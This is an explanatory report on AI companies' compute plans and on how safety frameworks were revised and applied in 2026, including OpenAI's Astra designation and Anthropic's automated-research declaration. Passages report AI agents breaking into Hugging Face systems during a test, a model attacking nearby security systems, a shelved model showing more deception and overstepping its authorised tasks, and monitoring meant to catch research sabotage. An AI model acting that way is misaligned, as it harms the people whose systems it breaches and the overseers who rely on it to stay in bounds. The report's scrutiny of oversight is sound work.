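It's hard to tell how much the plan changed. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year, or $875 billion for the five years to 2030. At that rate, OpenAI cut its plan by almost a third in February and had nearly restored it by July. But if OpenAI always meant to spend most of the money after 2030, the February figure may not have been a cut. Stan adds that the February figure covered "compute" and the July one "computing power and infrastructure", so part of the increase may come from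 a change of definition.

OpenAI's partners finance much of the building. Its compute total could therefore rise between May and July even though the company lowered its forecast of the cash it would burn by 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion.

OpenAI's plan was still changing in the autumn. The company cut the target for a funding round by $10 billion, to about $20 billion, after some investors reduced their commitments (Dina, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, 2026). After candidates who favour restrictions on data centres won in the November elections, it discussed revising its expected capacity for 2027 (Radar Digital, *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027*, 2026).

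### Six gigawatts from AMD

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of chips from the chipmaker AMD, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a fixed price of one cent each. OpenAI earns the first batch with the first gigawatt, and the rest as its purchases grow towards six gigawatts and AMD's share price reaches set levels. The warrants give OpenAI a strong reason to keep buying, and they give both companies a reason to favor a large announced total.

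The first deliveries seem to have begun on time. In July 2026 AMD said its new servers would start shipping by the end of the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). AMD then recorded a $1,097 million cost in its third-quarter accounts for warrants it had given OpenAI and Meta. Colliander's *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (2026) explains that AMD did so that quarter because deliveries under the two agreements were starting.

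The reported cost is good evidence because it comes from a listed company's accounts rather than a press release. But it doesn't show that a gigawatt has arrived, because it combines two customers and is in dollars rather than gigawatts. The agreement promised only that deployment would start in the second half of 2026, so a small first shipment would arguably be enough to meet that commitment.

In November the cloud company TensorWave announced that it would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD-powered capacity for six years (Dina, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, 2026). None of it is due before 2027. Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) notes that TensorWave runs only 35 megawatts today and would have to grow about thirteenfold by early 2028. The companies haven't named the sites or disclosed whether this capacity counts towards the six gigawatts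 in the OpenAI-AMD plan.

| Part of the plan | Gigawatts | Share of headline | What an outsider could verify in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 6 | 100% | AMD and OpenAI signed an agreement |
| Later purchases | 5 | 83% | The warrants reward them |
| First gigawatt | 1 | 17% | Some deliveries had begun |
| Capacity with TensorWave | 0.457 | 8% | TensorWave had announced a contract |
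| Running | Undisclosed | Unknown | No amount |

The rows may overlap, since TensorWave's capacity might belong to the first gigawatt, to the other five, or to neither. Between 17% and 24% (1.457 ÷ 6) of the plan therefore has a start date or a named supplier. An outsider can't confirm that any of the planned capacity is running, although some of it may well be.

A newer agreement, for AMD to supply Anthropic with two gigawatts of GPUs, will be easier to assess. James (2026), in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*, reports that the whole first gigawatt, rather than just the first shipment, is due in the first half of 2027.

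### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic disclosed much more about its spending as it prepared to go public. On 2 November 2026 it reported about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, "substantially all" for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Eight days later it raised the total to $900.9 billion.

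Anthropic's first filing, in October, left the total blank, and published estimates differed depending on which contracts they included. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counted $630 billion in seven contracts, of which $441 billion (70%) was non-cancellable. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with leased chips. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the total at roughly $800 billion.

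*Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that $70.7 billion (8%) is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion (50%) before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, which is slightly less than the amount due in those first 12 months, and many of its customers can leave with little or no notice.

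Unlike Anthropic's safety framework, each of these contracts has a supplier on the other side who can sue for payment.

The contracts would also make a long pause expensive. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count, and its share offering, priced on 18 November, was worth another $79 billion to the company before fees (Anthropic 2026). If Anthropic had no revenue, that $210 billion would cover these obligations for a little over two years. The money would last longer if Anthropic paused only the training of new models, because it could still sell its existing ones. But Anthropic no longer promises to budget for a pause.

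The filing shows only what Anthropic has contracted for. Anthropic owes money for capacity that may arrive late or that it may never need. Some of its agreements also do not fix the amount. One with Amazon is for "up to five gigawatts", according to an announcement carried by GIC, an Anthropic investor.

OpenAI filed confidentially for its own public offering in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Until OpenAI publishes that filing, outsiders can only compare Anthropic's disclosed obligations with OpenAI's announcements and leaked presentations.

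### Obligations and forecasts in securities law

American securities law treats a purchase obligation as a present fact. A company that misreports the contract's terms has made a false statement, even if it later pays every bill. A forward-looking statement is a projection, plan or objective, or an assumption behind one, and it can turn out wrong without having been false or misleading when the company made it.

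A compute plan can include both commitments and forecasts. Anthropic's $900.9 billion is a total of obligations, but the $451.6 billion it projects by the end of 2030 is partly a forecast because it depends on when suppliers deliver.

The safe harbour in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies from some private lawsuits over forward-looking statements. It applies if the company labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about important factors that could lead to a different result. It also applies if the statement was immaterial, or if the investor who sues can't prove that the company knew it was false or misleading.

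The safe harbour for forward-looking statements does not cover initial public offerings, companies that don't already file public reports, or financial statements prepared under standard accounting rules. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the sale as an initial public offering, so Anthropic couldn't rely on the safe harbour for its plans there. Courts may still protect a forecast that came with specific warnings, under an older doctrine. But people who bought the shares can sue Anthropic over a material misstatement in the final registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them.

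The safe harbour didn't cover OpenAI's Stargate announcement either, because OpenAI wasn't a reporting company. This made little practical difference, since someone who read the announcement but bought no securities has no claim under these laws anyway.

### Public targets in Britain and Europe

Government plans also mix near-term commitments with long-range targets. The UK Compute Roadmap of July 2025 set a target of expanding the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers, twentyfold to 420 "AI exaflops" by 2030, with more than £1 billion of funding. An AI exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second at the low precision that AI uses. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully the same month, supplied about 21 exaflops, or 5% of the target.

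The Roadmap also estimated that Britain would need at least six gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030. This larger figure is a forecast of need, and private companies would have to build most of the capacity. The government can fairly be blamed if it misses the supercomputer target, because it is paying for the machines.

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it wanted to raise €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, and later said there would be up to five. By June it had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 countries, but an expression of interest commits a bidder to even less than a letter of intent does. The Commission had hoped to open the formal competition by the end of 2025 but postponed it to 2026. At the start of 2026, it had selected no gigafactories and the plan had added no computing capacity.

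### Why planners buy options

Planners can reply that nobody should commit to all of a ten-gigawatt plan at once. Amodei argued in December 2025 that a company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring. If the company buys too little, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it can't pay. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible.

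An example shows why options are attractive. Suppose Larkmoor, the invented AI company, is equally likely to need one gigawatt or three. Each gigawatt costs $10 billion a year whether or not Larkmoor uses it, and brings in $15 billion a year if it does.

| Larkmoor's contract | Profit if it needs 1 GW | Profit if it needs 3 GW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GW, firm | −$15 billion | $15 billion | $0 |
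| 1 GW, firm | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| 1 GW, firm, plus a $2 billion option on 2 GW more | $3 billion | $13 billion | $8 billion |

The option is the best choice here, and it would be worth buying at any price below $5 billion. Without it, Larkmoor might have to rent computers at short notice. Anthropic did so in the third quarter of 2026, spending $5 billion on short-term compute that it said cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It named this as a main reason for its operating loss.

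This is a good reason for building in stages, and it applies to the Ohio campus, where a guarantee for the first phase leaves the partners free to reconsider the second. But it doesn't justify quoting the stages as one number. Larkmoor could announce "one gigawatt under contract, with an option on two more", and investors, rivals and the local power company would know how much to expect.

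## Whether revisions weaken promises, and whether readers can tell

When OpenAI changed its compute total, readers could compare the old number with the new one. Changes to a safety framework are harder to spot, because a company may rewrite dozens of promises at once and explain the result in a short announcement. Revising a framework doesn't in itself break a promise, and METR notes that frameworks commonly provide for periodic updates. Critics think the revisions weaken the promises, though defenders say they reflect what companies have learned.

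The Midas Project's Watchtower is a public log of edits to AI companies' policy documents, including edits the companies never announced. Drawing on this work, Gallagher writes that safety commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with releasing a model. The log is good for finding such cases, but it can't show how common they are, because it doesn't count the promises that stayed the same or became stronger.

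### How to count silent changes

Zhu made that count in September 2026, using the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. The collection also includes whatever each company published to explain its revisions, such as a changelog, an announcement or a redline (a copy with every edit marked). Seven of the twelve had published more than one version.

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, matching each commitment in the earlier text with its counterpart in the later one and noting any new commitments. This produced 710 commitment instances. A change counts as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how firmly they must act, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Rewording a sentence without changing its force doesn't count. Dropping an item introduced by "for example" doesn't count either, but dropping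 one from a list introduced by "including" does, because the company has committed to covering everything on such a list.

Zhu then classified each material change by what someone would learn from the company's account alone. A change counts as announced if they would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It counts as partly announced if the account covers the commitment, or its general type, but not the direction or substance of the change. Zhu classified all other material changes as silent.

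The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate does not. Anthropic's rewrite of its policy from version 2.2 to 3.0 contained 86 material changes, of which 28 were announced, 31 partly announced and 27 silent:

- Strict rate: (31 + 27) ÷ 86 = 67%
- Lenient rate: 27 ÷ 86 = 31%

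Across the eight revisions that companies explained at all, the strict rate was 64% (252 of 392 changes) and the lenient rate was 30% (118 of 392).

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened or added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 32 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 30 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 12 | 57% | 24% |
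| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 15 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 21 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 70 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 9 | 12 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 13 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | 45 | No account | No account |

Longer explanations didn't reliably help. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its framework, while Google DeepMind published 358 words about version 3.1 of its own and had the lowest strict rate.

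These rates leave out files that companies replaced without changing the version number. Zhu found nine, most with trivial differences. But in March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a text that no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable existing ones. Two readers could therefore have had copies with the same name and version number but different rules.

### More weakening, and vaguer descriptions of it

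Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated one. This supports the critics, but the figure excludes 173 new commitments. If these count as improvements, roughly 250 changes strengthened or added a commitment, slightly more than the 230. Meta mostly added commitments, while Anthropic's version 3.0 weakened, removed or relocated 56 and strengthened or added 30. These counts don't measure importance, so dropping a promise to pause counts the same as shortening a list of test methods.

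On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu suggests that this fits a theory that organisations advertise what they add more than what they loosen, but a breakdown of the figures supports a milder conclusion.

| Change | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 57 (30%) | 69 (37%) | 61 (33%) | 187 |
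| Strengthened | 26 (48%) | 12 (22%) | 16 (30%) | 54 |
| Added | 57 (38%) | 53 (35%) | 41 (27%) | 151 |

Companies left 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings out of their accounts of revisions, a difference that could easily be chance. The main difference was that they described weakenings more vaguely.

Until September 2025, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research applied to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The new version applies to a model that "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially "from historical rates". Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, so Zhu counts the change as partly announced.

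Google DeepMind removed the fixed baseline as well as "2x", which was arguably only an example. Removing the baseline matters if progress speeds up gradually. Suppose AI advances by one unit a year from 2020 to 2024, two units a year from 2025 to 2027, and three units in 2028. Under the old wording, progress would have doubled in 2025, but under the new wording Google DeepMind could compare 2028 with the previous three years and find an increase of only 50%. The company also dropped "can", so on a plain reading a model that could speed up research no longer meets the threshold until someone has used it to do so.

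OpenAI announced one weakening of its safety framework in the April 2025 revision but not another. Its changelog listed a clause that lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards in response to a rival's conduct, and Fortune reported criticism of that clause the next day. In the earlier version, OpenAI had also promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing. The revised version had only a clause that left the use of outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the changelog's twelve items mentioned this change.

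### Promises that move to another list

A company that lists its promises separately from its hopes for the industry can weaken a promise by moving it to the second list. Suppose Larkmoor, the invented AI company, promises an outside audit and later moves that sentence to a list of things all developers should do. Someone who searches the new document for "audit" will still find the word, but Larkmoor no longer has to arrange an audit.

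Zhu classifies a commitment as relocated if it survives only in a separate document or a non-binding list of recommendations. Eight of the 306 changes were relocations, and six of those were silent on the strict reading. With so few cases, the underlying rate of silence among relocations could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 93%.

The number of relocations is low partly because the method counts a change as a weakening if a weaker version of the promise remains in the main text. For example, Zhu matched Anthropic's old promise to pause training with its narrower promise to delay if it has a clear lead. This change therefore isn't one of the eight relocations, although many people would say that Anthropic moved the rest of the promise into its industry-wide recommendations.

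In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to develop plans for auditing its security programme. It expected the audits to include independent checks of its risk assessments and tests by well-known experts. Version 3.0 dropped this passage. The nearest equivalent is a sentence in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework about regularly testing and independently reviewing its security controls.

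The new sentence is vaguer but may be easier to enforce under SB 53. Outsiders can't tell whether it was already there when Anthropic dropped the original passage in February 2026, because Zhu found it in the July version and Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier ones.

### How far to trust the numbers

Zhu was the study's only author, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. Using Claude creates a possible conflict of interest, since Anthropic's revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes used to calculate the main rates. Any bias doesn't obviously favour Anthropic, since the results for its rewrite are unfavourable.

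Two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and whether they weakened a promise. But they chose the same label ("announced", "partly announced" or "silent") only 76% of the time. Adjusted for chance, their agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions.

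Nearly all these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced. The 64% figure and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings both depend on that distinction, so they are less certain than they look. The strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55% under the models' codes and 58% under Zhu's, which suggests the overall finding is roughly right.

The models agreed with Zhu 94% of the time on whether a company had mentioned a change at all. But the lenient rate was 53% before Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. It fell to 30% mainly because Zhu reclassified many changes from silent to partly announced, and a check of those cases by a second person would be useful. The rates also depend on how finely one divides a document. If each section counts as one unit, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

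Some of the weakenings are debatable too. When a change both strengthened and weakened a commitment, Zhu counted it as a weakening. In 2026 Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". But the old rule already allowed release once safeguards had reduced the risk to a moderate level, and the new one also requires strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attacks. Leaving out the mixed changes lowers the share of weakenings from 75% to 70%.

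Zhu stresses that a silent change isn't evidence that a company meant to hide something. Changelog writers may list the changes they planned and overlook the smaller ones that followed. The study also doesn't compare AI companies with others, so it doesn't show whether banks or airlines, for example, explain their revisions any better.

### Learning or erosion

Nobody has counted how many of the 230 weakenings were sound corrections. If companies revised their rules only to fix mistakes, and the original rules were too strict as often as too lenient, companies would have loosened about as many rules as they tightened. They tightened 76, so corrections would explain about 76 of the weakenings and leave 154 unexplained. If the rules were too strict twice as often as too lenient, corrections would explain 152 and leave 78. To explain nearly all 230 as corrections, the defenders have to assume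 that the rules were too strict about three times as often as too lenient.

Anthropic wrote that it chose its first threshold for models that can copy themselves partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the danger. A cautious company in that position might well start with rules that are too strict and loosen them later. But commercial pressure would also lead companies to loosen more rules than they tightened, so counting the changes in each direction can't settle which explanation is right.

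The reasons for individual changes are better evidence. For example, Anthropic explained in 2024 why it would test its models less often, and outsiders could check whether the tests improved as a result. But for 104 of the 230 weakenings (45%), the company either published no account or didn't mention the change. Those changes may have been sensible, but outsiders have no explanation to assess. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al.) similarly concludes that outsiders can't easily distinguish adaptation from weakening when companies don't explain their revisions, especially around major releases.

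Readers may still doubt a revision when the company gives a good reason for it. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It published a redline and explained that the main danger from weapons-related misuse was large numbers of people bypassing the safeguards, rather than a few employees stealing the model. That argument is plausible, but it would have been equally so when Anthropic wrote the standard, and the change came eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, the company's first model under ASL-3. Anthropic could have removed much of the suspicion by stating whether its security already met the old standard.

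xAI gave outsiders even less to judge. In June 2026 it replaced its numerical limit on lying in the MASK test, which it had declined to apply to its coding model, with general criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and Zhu found no explanation. A single test may well be a poor basis for deciding on a release. But if xAI had concluded that, it could have published its reasons and named a better test.

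Some revisions that weaken a promise may be right in principle but open to abuse. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls it generally sensible for a company to ask how much its model adds to existing risk. Zhu counts Google DeepMind's adoption of such a comparison as a weakening, since the company can now cite its rivals' models to justify a release. Whether the change was a sound correction depends on how Google DeepMind uses the comparison. If the company published both the total risk and the amount its model added, outsiders could see when the comparison had changed a decision.

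Companies could make it easier to tell whether a revision weakens a promise by testing their next model against both the old rule and the new one. If the model passes both, the revision didn't change the result. If it passes only the new one, the company should have to explain why the old rule was wrong.

### A duty to list each change

California requires large developers to justify material modifications to their frameworks, and the EU Code requires a changelog explaining how and why a framework has changed. Zhu argues that a company can meet either duty with a general description, without identifying the individual promises it changed. The strict rate was 60% for the three explained revisions before California's law took effect and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect.

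Zhu therefore proposes an "enumeration duty", under which a company would list every material change to a commitment, state its direction, and let readers check each entry against the text. Anthropic makes a similar promise in version 3.0 of its policy, which says the changelog will record differences from the previous version. But the changelog entry for version 3.0 itself is two sentences long and links to an announcement.

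Zhu says a redline would satisfy the duty, and Anthropic has published one for most of its recent revisions. The redline for version 3.1 marked all five material changes, while the written summaries omitted or only partly announced two of them. But a redline marks spelling corrections and broken promises in the same way, so readers have to work out which changes weaken a commitment. For a complete rewrite like version 3.0, it would mark almost the whole document. A list of the 86 material changes would be far more useful, preferably alongside the full comparison.

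A company that writes its own list of changes could call a weakening a clarification or decide that it isn't material. Even careful readers disagree about some changes, so a regulator would have trouble punishing every questionable label. If companies had to show the old and new wording side by side, readers could judge for themselves whether a promise had become weaker or stronger. The European AI Office already receives each signatory's updates and could check a sample of the entries.

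The work involved would also be a weak reason for companies to object, because language models can prepare a first draft for staff to correct. These models also make it easier for outsiders to compare versions, which weakens the case for a legal duty. A company's own list would still be useful, because outsiders can find a changed sentence but can't be sure whether the company meant to change the promise.

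A more serious worry is that companies would write vaguer promises to avoid embarrassing entries, much as they might to avoid fines. The duty would therefore work best alongside minimum requirements for a framework's contents. The duty should also cover promises that move to another document, requiring the company to link to the new text and state whether it still considers itself bound by it.

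## What happened when the distant case arrived

Comparing two versions of a safety framework shows how a company has changed its rules for future models, but not whether it will follow them once such a model exists. Outsiders had two opportunities to check this in 2026. In September, OpenAI classed its Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity, a level none of its models had reached before. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

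### OpenAI's partial halt

OpenAI's April 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, which it had not yet done. The framework did describe a process for choosing them, in which OpenAI would select safeguards for each way a model might cause severe harm, decide how to measure them, and set the minimum effectiveness required. OpenAI also promised to start this work when a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

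The first slowdown had a different cause. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. It had not been monitoring the model responsible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

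According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and it told the public the next day. It paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Four days after restarting the run, OpenAI announced in one post that it classed Astra as Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

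| What OpenAI did | When | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | After the breach | The breach |
| Paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls | From 7 August | Possible Critical ability |
| Monitored all use of tools by Astra | From 7 August | Possible Critical ability |
| Held back its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Both |
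| Restricted access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities | At release | Critical ability |

Whether OpenAI followed its halting rule depends on when the rule began to apply. If the rule applied only after a formal designation, OpenAI never had to halt, because it announced the designation and the adequate safeguards together. If the rule applied as soon as Critical ability seemed likely, OpenAI broke it by continuing smaller-scale Astra training in August before publishing any Critical standard.

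The framework partly supports the lenient reading, since it calls for extra safeguards rather than a halt when OpenAI only forecasts that a model will become Critical. OpenAI could also argue that the controls it was writing in August were the missing standard, so any work that met them could go ahead. But on the lenient reading, a company can avoid a halt by delaying the designation until its safeguards are ready. OpenAI doesn't appear to have tried to game the rule, since it shared its suspicion within a day, but a company under more pressure might keep quiet for longer.

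### Rules written in August

OpenAI wrote many of the detailed rules for Astra only as the model approached the threshold. By 18 August it required stronger isolation for any research that ran model-written code. It had also extended its monitoring, which had previously covered only the training and internal uses it considered riskiest. If the new monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

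The monitoring took a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that it used about 20% as much as the models being monitored, and it did not cover everything. If those models used half of a research cluster, for example, monitoring them would take another 10% of the cluster. Constantin's description of the monitoring as taking "a fifth of the machine" is therefore an overstatement.

In September OpenAI finally described what safeguards for a Critical model in cybersecurity have to achieve. They must robustly stop malicious users from carrying out the most serious attacks, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. In published OpenAI tests designed to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards might have caught some of the requests Astra didn't refuse.

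These are improvements, but OpenAI did not publish the score it had required. An outsider can't tell whether 85% would have delayed the release, or whether OpenAI would have accepted 70%.

Another test checked whether models would attack nearby security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. How reassuring Astra's result is depends on the number of cases. If it made no attempts in 20 cases, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. If it made none in 300, that upper limit would fall to about 1%.

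OpenAI released Astra on restricted terms. A small group of testers got its most advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and a programme for defenders was to follow. Everyone else got a version with extra monitoring that could stop a task partway through. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI accepted that Astra would be somewhat less useful to paying customers, which is modest evidence that it took the designation seriously. It also didn't cite rivals' weaker safeguards as a reason to relax its own, although its framework would have allowed that in some circumstances.

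### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the first Astra its "most aligned model to date", so good results for one version evidently don't guarantee good results for the next.

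Shelving the model is stronger evidence of restraint than the August delays, because OpenAI gave up a planned release over test results. OpenAI seems to have lost fairly little, though, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Outsiders also can't tell whether the framework required the decision. The framework mentions deception as a sign of misalignment but sets no passing score, so OpenAI's leaders may simply have judged the model unfit.

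OpenAI also paused training of its newest models in late September, after reports of agents behaving unexpectedly in sensitive areas, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). It had restarted its large training run about a month earlier.

### A framework still being rewritten

In August OpenAI said it needed an approach broader than its Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as an admission that the framework was outdated. But when OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. In that version, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

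After the designation, on 28 September, OpenAI also proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a major reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would do this with a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague would write a dissenting report on the safety argument, and each of the senior leaders reviewing it, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, could veto the run.

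These checks would have been useful in August. OpenAI was already using them by late September, but presented them as guidelines that would change and was still working on a framework to codify them.

By November OpenAI had opened some of its work to outsiders. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The April 2025 framework had left outside testing to OpenAI's discretion. On 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at each stage from research to release, including sandboxes to contain models and close monitoring of their behaviour.

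OpenAI said it did all this because developing and testing a model inside the company becomes more dangerous as the model becomes more capable. It had recognised that danger in its 2025 framework, which applied the Critical rules during development but lacked detail. OpenAI added much of that detail only after an accident.

### Anthropic's threshold, met by expectation

Anthropic made its declaration on 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its share offering. It said it had based the declaration on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

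In its Roadmap, Anthropic had called it plausible that its systems would reach this level "as soon as early 2027". The declaration doesn't show that they reached it early, because the policy lets Anthropic declare the threshold met based only on an expectation and sets no limit on how far ahead that expectation can be. This gives early warning, but it also means that nobody can say exactly when the systems reached the threshold.

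The Roadmap lists five things Anthropic expected to have done by the time its AI became this capable. The table shows their status on the day of the declaration, according to the company's own log.

| Expectation | Status on 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Complete "moonshot" security projects | "Broadly achieved", without physical security |
| Develop world-class red-teaming and automated investigation of attacks | Red-teaming done; investigations open until 1 January 2027 |
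| Publish and advocate a roadmap for policymakers | Published in June; advocacy continuing |
| Achieve "eyes on everything" monitoring | Open until 1 January 2027 |
| Consistently audit alignment and uphold Claude's Constitution | Audits in use; dated goal retired, partly unmet |

Anthropic wrote that it expected to have accomplished "most of the goals" by then, "including" these five. On a plain reading, all five should have been finished, but at most two were. A more generous reader could count seven pieces of work, since the moonshot item covers two projects and the red-teaming item also includes attack investigations. By Anthropic's account, four of the seven (57%) were done, which barely counts as "most".

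The unfinished monitoring is the most worrying gap. As AI does more of a company's research, it has more opportunities to sabotage that research, and central logs are one of the main ways to catch sabotage. Anthropic's broadest security upgrade, which is not among the five, isn't due until July 2027. Still, Anthropic had not missed either open deadline, and it could finish the work for both before any model reaches the level it expects.

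### What the declaration required

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the main consequence is an outside review, which Anthropic must commission when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic must send reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must legally withhold, and assess whether the redactions in the public version were justified.

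Anthropic must publish a Risk Report at least every six months. The next is due by February 2027, six months after its August report, so the public might not see a review until March.

This duty may not apply even then. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the automated research threshold, but the company can also meet that threshold through an expected change in its overall pace of progress, which isn't a property of any particular model. If only future models justify the declaration, Anthropic could argue that none of the models in its next report is highly capable.

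It is also unclear whether the declaration requires Anthropic to publish a risk analysis. Anthropic must do so within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. If the declaration counted as such a determination, the analysis would be due on 10 December, but Anthropic could reasonably argue that it made no finding about a current model.

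The policy's promise to delay probably didn't apply either, because it applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, so Anthropic would have had trouble showing this.

### What METR saw and readers did not

METR had already reviewed some of the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this, and based its own conclusion partly on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including results from its own tests.

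On 20 October METR reached a similar verdict about Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

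Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of that report, and those examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave them out, since publishing them might help someone evade the monitoring. But readers of the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

METR published another assessment on 5 November, five days before the declaration. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate November review, METR said that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration.

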